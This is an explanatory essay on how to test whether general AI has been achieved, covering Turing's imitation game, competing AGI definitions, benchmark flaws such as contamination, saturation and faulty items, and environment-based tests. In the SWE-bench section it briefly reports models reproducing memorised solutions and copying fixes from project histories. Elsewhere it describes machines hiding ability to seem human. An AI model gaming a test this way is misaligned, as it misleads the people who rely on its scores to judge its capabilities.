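# How to test whether general artificial intelligence has been achieved

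## What it means to test for general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is an AI system that can do roughly the range of tasks that people can do. The term spread among researchers in the early 2000s, when most AI programs did one thing, such as playing chess, and some of them wanted a name for the broader aim. People still disagree about its exact meaning and about whether such a system exists, though some said in 2026 that one did. More test results will not end that argument while the two sides disagree about what result would count.

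Scientists usually deal with a vague concept by operationalising it, which means replacing it with a stated procedure whose outcome competent judges would agree on. Doctors, for example, call it a fever when a thermometer reads above about 38 degrees Celsius, rather than debating whether the patient feels hot. This loses some of the original idea, since a patient can be very ill at 37 degrees, but two doctors with the same thermometer will give the same answer.

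### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing took the same approach to the question "Can machines think?" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, one would have to find it by opinion poll, which he thought absurd. So he replaced the question with a game. In the first version, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and must say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

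Typed messages keep looks and voice out of the game and let the interrogator raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, 34,957 plus 70,764. His imaginary witness takes thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. Later in the paper he explains that a machine playing the game well would make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. He also granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still play badly, since its thinking might not resemble a person's. Failure is therefore weak evidence that a machine can't think, although success was supposed to be strong evidence that it can.

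Seventy-five years later, a machine succeeded. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games in which an interrogator had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine side by side, both claiming to be human. The most successful machine was GPT-4.5, a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it). When it was told to play a persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

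Few researchers take this as proof of generality, perhaps because the games tested so little of it. The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who knew little about the world and mostly answered in fewer than five words. In the transcripts, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The median game lasted eight messages, too few to sample the breadth of what people can do, even for an interrogator who wants to. Not knowing something was among the most reliable signs that a witness was human, so a machine gains by hiding much of the ability that a test of general intelligence should bring out.

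Jones and Bergen describe the game as a test of humanlikeness. They reject the charge that the machine won through tricks, arguing that a superficial slip can make it lose, but to win it has to seem more human than the person it is competing against. That is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 imitates people well in short chats, but it does not show that the model has general intelligence. The result is not merely a product of the short time limit, since *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes a 15-minute replication in which some models still passed, though by a narrower margin.

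### Where the term came from, and what it names

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races, but hardly anyone in AI noticed. A few years later, the researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book on broadly capable AI with Cassio Pennachin, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel told MIRI in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he worried this was too provocative, because narrow AI is real too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who knew nothing of Gubrud's paper, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*.

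Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on because researchers were frustrated with a field that had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. They agreed that they wanted something broader, but not on what should be broad.

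For Gubrud, AGI meant systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle. His definition concerns how many people's jobs the machine could take over. Goertzel and Pennachin's book instead emphasized learning, describing systems able "to learn to solve new problems" that they did not know about when their makers built them. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reports Legg's description of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which concerns the breadth of what it can already do.

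A system can satisfy one of these definitions without satisfying another. One that has absorbed every profession's textbooks and past cases, but cannot pick up a new card game from an hour's play, might come close to Legg's description but would fail Goertzel and Pennachin's. Legg's would instead exclude a system that could learn any game or trade, but only to the level of a willing beginner, though it might come close to Goertzel and Pennachin's. Such a system would also have little military or industrial use. Other definitions add further quantities, such as the economic value of the work a system can do.

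None of the three requires the machine to be conscious. Gubrud explicitly said that it need not be, and Morris and colleagues argue for leaving consciousness out because scientists have no agreed way to detect it. They want to define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of what goes on inside it. Most proposed tests take this approach, which goes back to Turing.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik raised a more basic objection, telling Scientific American that general intelligence, "artificial or natural", does not exist. She argued that different problems call for different abilities, some of which work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. Goertzel partly agrees, since he thinks no real system will ever be totally general. But some systems can handle a wider range of tasks than others, and researchers can test for that without settling whether a single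 faculty is responsible.

### Definition, test and threshold

Much confusion about AGI comes from treating a definition, a test and a threshold as the same thing. For fever, the definition is a raised body temperature, the test is a thermometer reading, and the threshold is 38°C. People can agree on any one of these and disagree about the others.

Writers often quote 70% as the pass mark for Turing's game. The number comes from a forecast in Turing's paper that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from Turing's criterion, which was the comparison with the man and the woman. The choice of threshold changes the verdict on GPT-4.5 without its persona. Interrogators identified it correctly in 64% of games, which satisfies the forecast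 but falls well short of the even split that Jones and Bergen use as their pass mark.

Morris and colleagues leave the opposite gap. They grade general systems by comparison with skilled adults. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. But they don't specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must do well on to count as general, and they acknowledge that someone still has to build the standard set of tasks. Until then, two people can accept the scheme and place the same system at different levels.

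### What a score can hide

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The American bar exam becomes a benchmark when a developer gives it to a language model and publishes the score. A task environment is broader and includes everything outside the system that bears on the task. In Jones and Bergen's game, the machine could perceive only typed text and act only by sending messages of up to 300 characters. An interrogator replied to those messages, and the machine succeeded if it won the interrogator's vote. A cook in a stranger's kitchen works in a very different task environment, even if the cook and the machine could both take the same written exam on cookery.

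A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The bar exam works tolerably well for people because someone who passes it can usually do much of the other work that lawyers do. Mitchell objects that a machine with the same mark may lack the abilities that normally come with it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) complains that researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on benchmarks, uses intelligence as its example to show that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

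Contamination is a more mundane problem. If old bar exam papers and their sample answers were on the web when a developer gathered the training data, the model may be reproducing those answers, and its mark is weak evidence of how it would handle a new case. Even an uncontaminated benchmark stops being useful once it reaches saturation, the point at which scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. Turing's addition sum is an extreme case, since every pocket calculator gets it right.

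A score also means little without a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test under the same conditions. In an earlier version of the imitation game, where the interrogator talked to one witness at a time, people convinced the interrogator that they were human in only 66% of games, according to *Who are you?*. The best set-up of GPT-4, an older model, did so in 49.7%, which falls short of people's performance but by much less than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

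The harness is the software around a model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools during a test. Jones and Bergen's harness fed the model recent news and delayed each message by roughly a third of a second per character to imitate typing. Instant replies would presumably have revealed that the model was a machine, so the 73% is partly due to the harness. Tools can even change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events, which becomes a test of searching if the system can search the internet. They nevertheless favour testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use, and they would give the human participants the same tools.

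Lastly, a system can have a jagged profile, performing far above human level on some tasks and failing at others that people find easy. Computers have long done calculations beyond any human, while most robots struggle to turn a doorknob or fold laundry. Averaging such a system's scores over all tasks would make it look mediocre, hiding both its strengths and its failures.

### What a usable test needs, and who needs it

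A test for general AI needs an outcome that judges can agree on. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus once proposed five tasks for AGI, including understanding a novel and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Honest readers could disagree about whether a machine had understood *Middlemarch*, but anyone who finds a bug can show it to the others. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman suggested giving a system $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. Judges could easily check the result, though as Morris and colleagues observe, profit is a narrow measure.

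The test must also use tasks that the developer has not trained the system on. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets, with an independent third party checking both the tasks and the results. However, outsiders cannot inspect secret questions, so they have to trust that third party.

Testers have to state the standard of comparison before the test begins, and "human level" is too vague. Burnell and colleagues would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues would use only adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system that writes passable French does better than most of the world's adults, who can't write French, but may do worse than the average adult who can.

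A test also has to give its result in time for people to act on it. Defining general AI by the jobs actually lost to it would be hard to dispute, but the evidence would come only after the event, and it would depend on laws and customs as well as on the machine. Partly for this reason, Morris and colleagues ask what a system could do, not what companies have done with it. However, faster tests tend to be less realistic, because a multiple-choice exam can give a result within hours while the tasks people care about most can take months.

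How much a precise definition of AGI matters depends on who is using the term. Researchers can work with a vague one, but a forecaster who names a year for AGI needs a definition that lets somebody decide whether the forecast came true. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that people would probably not agree even on the year. Two companies whose contract changes when AGI arrives need a date and someone with the authority to declare it. Some government strategies already mention AGI, and the computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all of its definitions. A regulator therefore has to pick one and say how to check whether a system meets it. The public is in the weakest position to judge, since it mostly hears about AGI from companies with a product to sell.

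The proposals for meeting these needs start with fixed lists of tasks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell instead considers the kinds of environment a system can handle, and a more mathematical approach averages its performance over all possible environments. Other proposals compare a system with people ability by ability, put it into unfamiliar games, give it long stretches of real work, or wait for it to make an invention or a discovery. Forecasters, bettors and companies have written conditions for judges to apply. The claims made in 2026 have to be checked against all of these.

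## What fixed lists of tasks such as BIG-bench measure

The most direct way to test for breadth is to list many different tasks and count how many a system can do. The fullest such list for language models is the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, or BIG-bench, whose name refers to Turing's game. According to Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022), it contains 204 tasks on subjects including linguistics, common sense, programming, social bias and competitive games.

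### How BIG-bench worked

The organisers chose tasks by ten criteria. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, mentions three: a task had to make sense to people, current models had to fail at it, and it had to be "not solvable by memorizing the internet". One task is to name the film that a row of emojis describes. Quanta Magazine (2023) reported that the simplest models produced rambling text about "a man who is a man who is a man", middling ones answered *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex model answered *Finding Nemo* at once. Another task is to find the one winning move in a chess position described in text.

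Some tasks are files of questions paired with target answers, and a program compares the model's output with the target. Others are small Python programs that send the model text and evaluate what it writes next or the probability it assigns to the right answer. The model sees at most a few worked examples before each question.

The organisers also gave the tasks to human raters, who could search the internet. No model beat the best rater on any task, but the best model beat the average rater on some. On multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, for example, guessing would score 25%, the average rater scored about 61%, the best model about 76% and the best rater 100%. Scores rose slowly with model size. On one group of multiple-choice tasks, Google's BIG-G models scored nearly 33% with a few million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 42% with over a hundred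 billion.

On some tasks, though, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then jumped. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes a later study suggesting that these jumps depend on how researchers measure performance. Suppose a model has to work out a five-digit sum and gets no credit for a partly correct answer. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole sum right about 3% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 90%, which is less than double, it will get the whole sum right 59% of the time, almost twenty times as often as before.

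### The harder successors

Models soon caught up with the average human rater on many BIG-bench tasks. BIG-Bench Hard kept 23 tasks on which earlier models had not outperformed the average rater, as AIOZ's *BIG-bench* explains. It became a standard test of general reasoning, until the best models scored above 90% and developers stopped reporting scores on it.

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) found in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that those scores were partly due to the design of the questions. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers and another five had at most five, so a model could get many answers right by guessing. Some tasks also allowed shortcuts. One gives drawing commands and asks what shape they make, but the answer was a triangle whenever there were exactly three "draw a line" commands, so a model could identify triangles by counting commands. The questions were also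 short, averaging about 700 characters, and needed only a few steps of reasoning.

Kazemi and colleagues replaced each task with a similar but harder one. Sorting words alphabetically became sorting them in an alphabet with two letters swapped, and simple arithmetic became arithmetic with invented operations. They tried each draft on two Google models and kept making it harder until both scored below 70%. Of the models they then tested, the best general-purpose one got 23.9% of all questions right, and the best "reasoning" model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering) got 54.2%.

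The reasoning model, o3-mini, outperformed an ordinary model, GPT-4o, by the most on counting, planning and arithmetic. It did worse than GPT-4o at recognising sarcasm (24% against 38.5%) and at picking the funniest caption for a cartoon. A reader who saw only the overall result would think o3-mini was better at reasoning in general.

All three lists began with tasks that the models of the day failed. That is a sensible way to measure progress, but it means that none of the lists is a representative sample of what people can do. A model that scores 54% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard doesn't therefore have 54% of human reasoning ability, and even a model that scored 100% might lack some of it.

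### What gets onto a list

Practical constraints narrow the choice further. Testers want to run thousands of questions on every new model, so they favour tasks that are short, supply everything the model needs, and have an answer that a program can check. Kazemi and colleagues cite automatic checking as one reason for BIG-Bench Hard's success. This is an advantage, but much of what people do at work lacks these features. A manager settling a dispute between two employees has to find out what happened, and may not know for months whether the settlement worked.

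Usually somebody must also know the answer to a task beforehand, which excludes anything nobody has done yet. One complaint about BIG-bench is that none of its tasks require a system to invent an instrument. A few go beyond question and answer, such as playing a role in a mock trial, but adding more tasks that are convenient to test would not fill the gaps. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the gaps may also affect what developers build. He thinks AI systems may still be unable to keep learning over long periods partly because no strong benchmark measures this ability.

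### Why an average is not an ability

Even if a list contained the right kinds of task, its average score would still depend on how many of each kind it contained. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical agent (a program that acts in an environment) that has to find its way to a reward and succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. If the testers add 1,000 trials in which the reward is directly in front of the agent, and it passes them all, its score rises from 50% to 95.5% (1,050 of 1,100), even though it is no better at navigating.

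In general, the score is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each p is the system's success rate on one kind of item and each w is that kind's share of the list. Only the p's describe the system, since the list's compilers can change the w's at will. For navigation, one could at least argue about which distances matter in practice, but I doubt anyone could say what share of general intelligence consists of guessing films from emojis. Nguyen mentions the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis that small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially alter which method ranks first.

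An average score also doesn't show how a system fails. Burnell, Burden and colleagues compare two self-driving cars that complete the same share of their journeys safely. One struggles on winding roads in heavy fog, and the other occasionally crashes for no apparent reason. People could use the first car safely by avoiding those conditions, but they wouldn't know when to avoid using the second.

Kazemi and colleagues try to account for uneven performance by using a harmonic mean, which low scores pull down heavily. A system that scores 50% on each of two tasks and one that scores 90% and 10% have the same ordinary average, but their harmonic means are 50% and 18%. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, beat every general-purpose model on the ordinary average, but it scored 0% on two of the 23 tasks and fell behind two of those models on the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean seems better for testing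 generality, since a system that fails completely at some things is less general than one that is passable at everything. But it still depends on which tasks the compilers picked, and adding a batch of trivial ones would raise it, just as it would raise the ordinary average.

*Not a Number* proposes a more thorough remedy, modelling success as a function of what makes an item hard. The testers list features that should affect success, such as the distance to the reward, and some that should not, such as the reward's colour. They label every trial with these features and plot the success rate against them. Typically the curve starts high and falls as the trials get harder, and the point where it falls is the measure of capability.

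For example, suppose the original 100 navigation trials had put the reward at five distances, with 20 trials at each, and the agent had succeeded in 100%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 0% of them, for a total of 50 successes. The 1,000 easy trials all belong with the shortest distance, where the success rate was already 100%. Adding them changes none of the five rates, and the average of the rates stays at 50% because each distance counts equally, however many trials it has.

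Burnell, Burden and colleagues tried this on 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition whose tasks imitate experiments on animal cognition. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates on simple tasks of fetching a reward. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, and worse otherwise. Size and distance predicted little of Sparklemotion's performance, but it did much better when the reward was on its left than on its right. That left-side advantage counted toward its score as if it were navigation ability.

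The remedy works best where people already know what makes a task hard, and for most of BIG-bench they don't. A task that is harder for people may also not be harder for a model. While writing BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Kazemi and colleagues lengthened the logical expressions in one task, such as "(not True) or False", expecting the longer ones to be harder. The model did just as well, because it was writing a line of Python to evaluate them. To prevent this, they had to replace some of the "True"s with sentences like "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". A curve for navigation also doesn't measure other abilities, so somebody still has to decide which ones a general system needs. Psychologists face the same choice when they put together a battery of tests.

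### How lists wear out

A hard list of tasks can quickly become easy for AI systems, as happened recently in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report in Chinese. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. By September 2026, The Next Web (2026) was reporting 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, up from 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About a week later, Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

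The early and late scores are not quite comparable, because the test changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If the old version had marked correct answers to all 19 as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on it. These errors can't explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%, but the old scores probably understated what the models could do.

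OpenAI's involvement is another reason for caution. The company paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems Epoch was using to score models before the update, along with their solutions. However, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. The difference was not statistically significant, but if the model had benefited from the answers, you would expect it to do better on the 28.

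Saturation also doesn't mean that AI has mastered mathematics. Every Tier 4 problem has a known answer, which the model submits in a form that a program can check. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, instead uses 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify the proof, so nobody needs to know the answer in advance. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. This is a severe test, since Bloom picked the problems partly for their difficulty and almost every human mathematician would score zero. But the same model scored 97.6% on one set of hard mathematics problems and 3% on another within a few weeks.

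### Faulty items

Fixed lists of programming tasks have had even more problems. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from open-source software, along with the code at the time, and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. OpenAI had experienced engineers check 1,699 of these tasks and published the best 500 in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability.

In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Usually the tests were too strict. One, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never named. Other tests checked for features that the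 description didn't mention. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole list, because OpenAI audited only problems that its model had struggled with. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, so a good programmer who had never seen the answers might not score much above 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%.

Some of the answers were in the models' training data. OpenAI tested one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave a problem's description and the exact fix from only its identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

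OpenAI recommended a newer list, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a largely automated review found 200 of the list's 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers found 249. An independent audit on the forum LessWrong, *swe bench pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of cases unsolvable. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By OpenAI's lower count of broken tasks, only 73% of the tasks were sound, so the top model must have passed some broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the list because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

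Faulty items matter more as systems improve. Suppose the scoring rejects every correct answer on 5% of a list's items. Those items account for a tenth of the failures of a system that scores 50%, but half the failures of one that scores 90%. So a list is least reliable near the top of its scale, where people look to see whether a system has reached human level.

### What lists are good for

Researchers still have good reasons to use lists. A list is cheap to run, anyone with access to the items can repeat the test, and two systems that take it under the same conditions get comparable results. Nguyen points out that a fixed metric removes the ambiguity of the human judgment that Turing's game depends on. Adamczewski and Bloom make a similar case against relying on announcements that an AI has solved some famous problem, since these don't show how many other problems the system failed. Their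 list gives every system the same problems and budget, with no human help.

Combining many lists also reduces the influence of any one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from scores across all the benchmarks. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. This approach resembles the remedy in *Not a Number*, except that the index estimates difficulty from models' results rather than from a theory of what makes items hard. An easy benchmark that every model passes barely affects the index. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, provided that results from enough other models link those tests.

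The best score on the index has risen fairly steadily. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that it had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, scored 167. Such a steady trend would be unlikely if each benchmark measured only skills specific to that benchmark. Models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others, which is some evidence that developers are improving something broader than performance on particular tests.

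The index is weaker evidence about generality. Scores might rise together because one ability underlies them all, or because developers work on programming, mathematics and science at the same time, and the index does not show which. A system with uneven abilities also gets the same number as one with even abilities if their results balance out. No point on the scale corresponds to a person, so a score of 167 cannot be placed above or below AGI. The index can only include abilities that somebody has turned into a benchmark, so a system could gain another 14 points next year without getting any better at settling the dispute between the two employees.

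## Defining general AI by the environments a system can handle

One could define generality by the kinds of environment a system can handle instead of by named tasks. A system would be general if it could handle every kind of environment that people can handle. For example, settling a dispute between two employees is hard to put on a list of tasks because some of the facts are hidden, the two people may react unpredictably, and the result comes late. A doctor treating a chronic illness and a farmer deciding what to plant face the same kinds of conditions.

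### Russell's definition

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defines general-purpose AI as a system capable of "quickly learning" to do well in "any task environment" that people, or groups of people, can handle well. He names no tasks, so whether a system qualifies depends largely on how one reads "quickly learning", "any" and "groups".

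"Quickly learning" means that the system can start the test without knowing how to do a job, but must learn it without its makers spending a year training it for that purpose. Russell does not say how quickly it must learn. In the Future of Life Institute conversation *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he said that a child can recognise giraffes for life after seeing one drawing in a picture book, while the deep learning systems of the time needed thousands or even millions of pictures.

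He attributed the difference mainly to prior knowledge, since a child already knows a good deal about animals and about what makes two of them the same kind. If he is right, a fair test should start counting learning time when the person or machine meets the new environment, and ignore earlier upbringing or training. This rule benefits today's language models, because their training covers much of what people have written, but it also benefits a 30-year-old learning poker, who draws on what they learned growing up.

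The definition covers any environment where people do well, so one failure refutes the claim that a system is general, but no number of successes can prove it. A general system need not do what nobody can, such as predict the flip of a fair coin.

The word "groups" in Russell's definition raises the bar considerably, because a company can do things no single person can, such as design an airliner. Russell imagines everyone having the use of "an entire organization composed of software agents and physical robots" that could build bridges, improve crop yields or cook dinner for a hundred guests. A system that matched any one professional would rank high on the scale of Morris and colleagues, which compares systems with individual adults, but it could still fall short of Russell's definition. Russell sets no limit on the size of the group, so his definition, taken literally, includes the large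 collaboration of scientists that first detected gravitational waves.

### How Go differs from the rest of the world

In an interview, Russell said that mastering the board game Go is weak evidence of general ability because players can see everything that matters on the board and know all the rules. They also have only a couple of hundred legal moves at any point, and a game lasts only a couple of hundred moves.

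Outside the game, people can't directly observe much of what matters and have to infer it from clues that arrive over time. They also have to learn many of the rules as they go, and they have far more possible actions. Russell counted about 600 muscles, each of which a person could in principle move about ten times a second. That makes 6,000 small actions a second, or a trillion in a little over five years, and people make plans that last longer than that.

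In the conversation with Pinker, Russell suggested that people can plan five years ahead because they plan in units much larger than muscle movements, such as taking a course or doing a PhD, which they inherit with their language. He thought AI researchers did not yet understand how a machine could acquire such units. In his 2022 essay, which like the conversation predates ChatGPT, he still listed making decisions over long timescales and using accumulated knowledge in learning among the abilities that would need a conceptual breakthrough.

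He also thought that, after mastering Go, researchers should ask which of the game's convenient features their methods rely on and try to do without them, rather than move on to a variant of Go or to chess with three queens. The same idea can guide a test. If testers can remove each convenient feature, they can find out which ones a system needs.

### Seven properties of an environment

Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, classifies environments by seven properties. An environment is fully observable if the system can perceive everything relevant to its decision, as in chess, and partially observable if it can't, as in poker. It is deterministic if the present situation and the system's action determine what happens next. Backgammon is not deterministic, because of the dice. In an episodic environment, each decision is independent of earlier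 ones. For example, a machine that removes faulty parts from a conveyor belt can judge each part separately. In a sequential environment, such as chess, an early decision affects later ones.

A static environment, such as a crossword, stays the same while the system thinks, but a dynamic one, such as traffic, keeps changing. Discrete environments have separate positions and moves, like the squares of a chessboard. In continuous ones, quantities such as speed vary smoothly. An environment may contain one agent or several, which may compete or cooperate. The system may or may not know the environment's rules, which is a separate matter from how much of the environment it can observe. A poker player knows the rules but can't see the other players' cards, whereas a newcomer to cricket can see the whole field without knowing how a batsman gets out.

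### Putting the properties into numbers

Most of these properties come in degrees, and a standard piece of mathematics lets one measure them. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes an environment by the following:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
- A, the set of actions the system can take
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the system takes action a in state s
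- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, the set of observations the system can receive
- O(o | s′, a), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the world got there. At each step the system acts, the world changes according to T, and the system receives a reward and an observation. It never receives the state itself. The best it can do is to keep a belief b(s), which is a probability for each possible state, and update it after every observation:

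b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state of the world, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that would explain the new observation. The symbol ∝ means that one then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a taxi driver thinks there is a 20% chance that the bridge ahead is closed. The radio then reports that it is closed, and such reports are right 90% of the time. "Closed" gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and "open" gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the driver should now put the chance that the bridge is closed at about 69% (0.18 out of 0.26).

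Hidden information is the uncertainty that remains in the belief after everything the system has observed. One can measure it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty that a well-chosen yes-or-no question resolves. Go has zero bits of hidden information. In two-player Texas hold'em, a form of poker, each player starts with two private cards. The opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs from the other 50 cards, or about 10.3 bits before anyone bets. This measure also counts hidden facts that don't affect the decision, so a better one is how much more reward the best possible player would earn by seeing everything.

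Unpredictability is the uncertainty about the next state given the present state and action. A chess move has zero bits of unpredictability, a coin toss has one, and a die roll has about 2.6. If the system doesn't know the rules, T is hidden from it, and a tester can compare its predictions with those of someone who knows T.

The horizon is the number of steps between an action and the rewards that depend on it. γ roughly indicates how far ahead the designer wants the system to look. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one. But the designer chooses γ, so a more informative measure is how far ahead a planner has to look before looking further stops improving its results.

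The distinction between hidden information and unpredictability is partly a matter of convention. Once the dealer has shuffled a deck, its order is fixed, so one could call the next card hidden rather than random. Any test that treats the two as separate properties therefore needs a rule for telling them apart. A workable rule is to call something hidden if the system can get clues to it and unpredictable if it can't. In poker, an opponent's cards are hidden because their bets give clues to them, while the next card from the deck is unpredictable.

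### A test with 16 cells

For example, one could build a test by turning four of these properties into yes-or-no questions. Does the environment hide something that matters? Is it unpredictable, through chance or unknown rules? Does more than a working day pass between an action and its result? Does the world change while the system is thinking? Each of five familiar activities has a different set of answers.

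| Activity | Hides something? | Unpredictable? | Result over a day away? | Changes meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A game of Go | No | No | No | No |
| A hand of poker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Driving a taxi | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A month-long software project | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Running a laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers depend on the details of the task, so a tester has to classify a particular version of it. Go counts as predictable only if one ignores the opponent's choices, as the textbook does. The software project here has a fixed specification. Bugs are hidden in the code, but the computer does the same thing each time it runs the same program, and the code stays the same until somebody changes it. If the client kept revising the specification, the project would become unpredictable and would change while the programmer was thinking, which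 would put it in the same category as the laboratory.

Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers, or cells. The five activities fall into five of them. Backgammon adds a sixth because its players can see everything but can't predict the dice. Correspondence chess adds a seventh because a game may last more than a year. The tester draws environments from all 16 cells, gives the system a limited time to learn each one, and compares its performance with a human standard. The system must reach that standard in every cell to pass.

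In the 16-cell test, extra successes in one cell can't make up for failure in another, so a system that outperformed everyone in 15 cells but failed in the last would not pass. This avoids one fault of averaging over a list, where a batch of easy items can raise the score.

The cells also help to explain failures. For each property, the cells form eight pairs that differ only in that property. If a system does well in all eight cells where nothing is hidden and badly in their eight partners, the tester knows that hidden information is the problem. Comparing Go with taxi driving can't identify the cause, because they differ in three of the four properties and in much else.

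The choice of four properties is arbitrary, however, and each additional property doubles the number of cells, so using all seven from the textbook would give 128.

### Building environments to order

Ordinary human work covers the combinations of environment properties unevenly. Most of it involves hidden information and conditions that keep changing. It is hard to think of a natural task that takes months, has no hidden information and is entirely predictable, yet changes while the person doing it is thinking, so testers would have to build some of the environments themselves.

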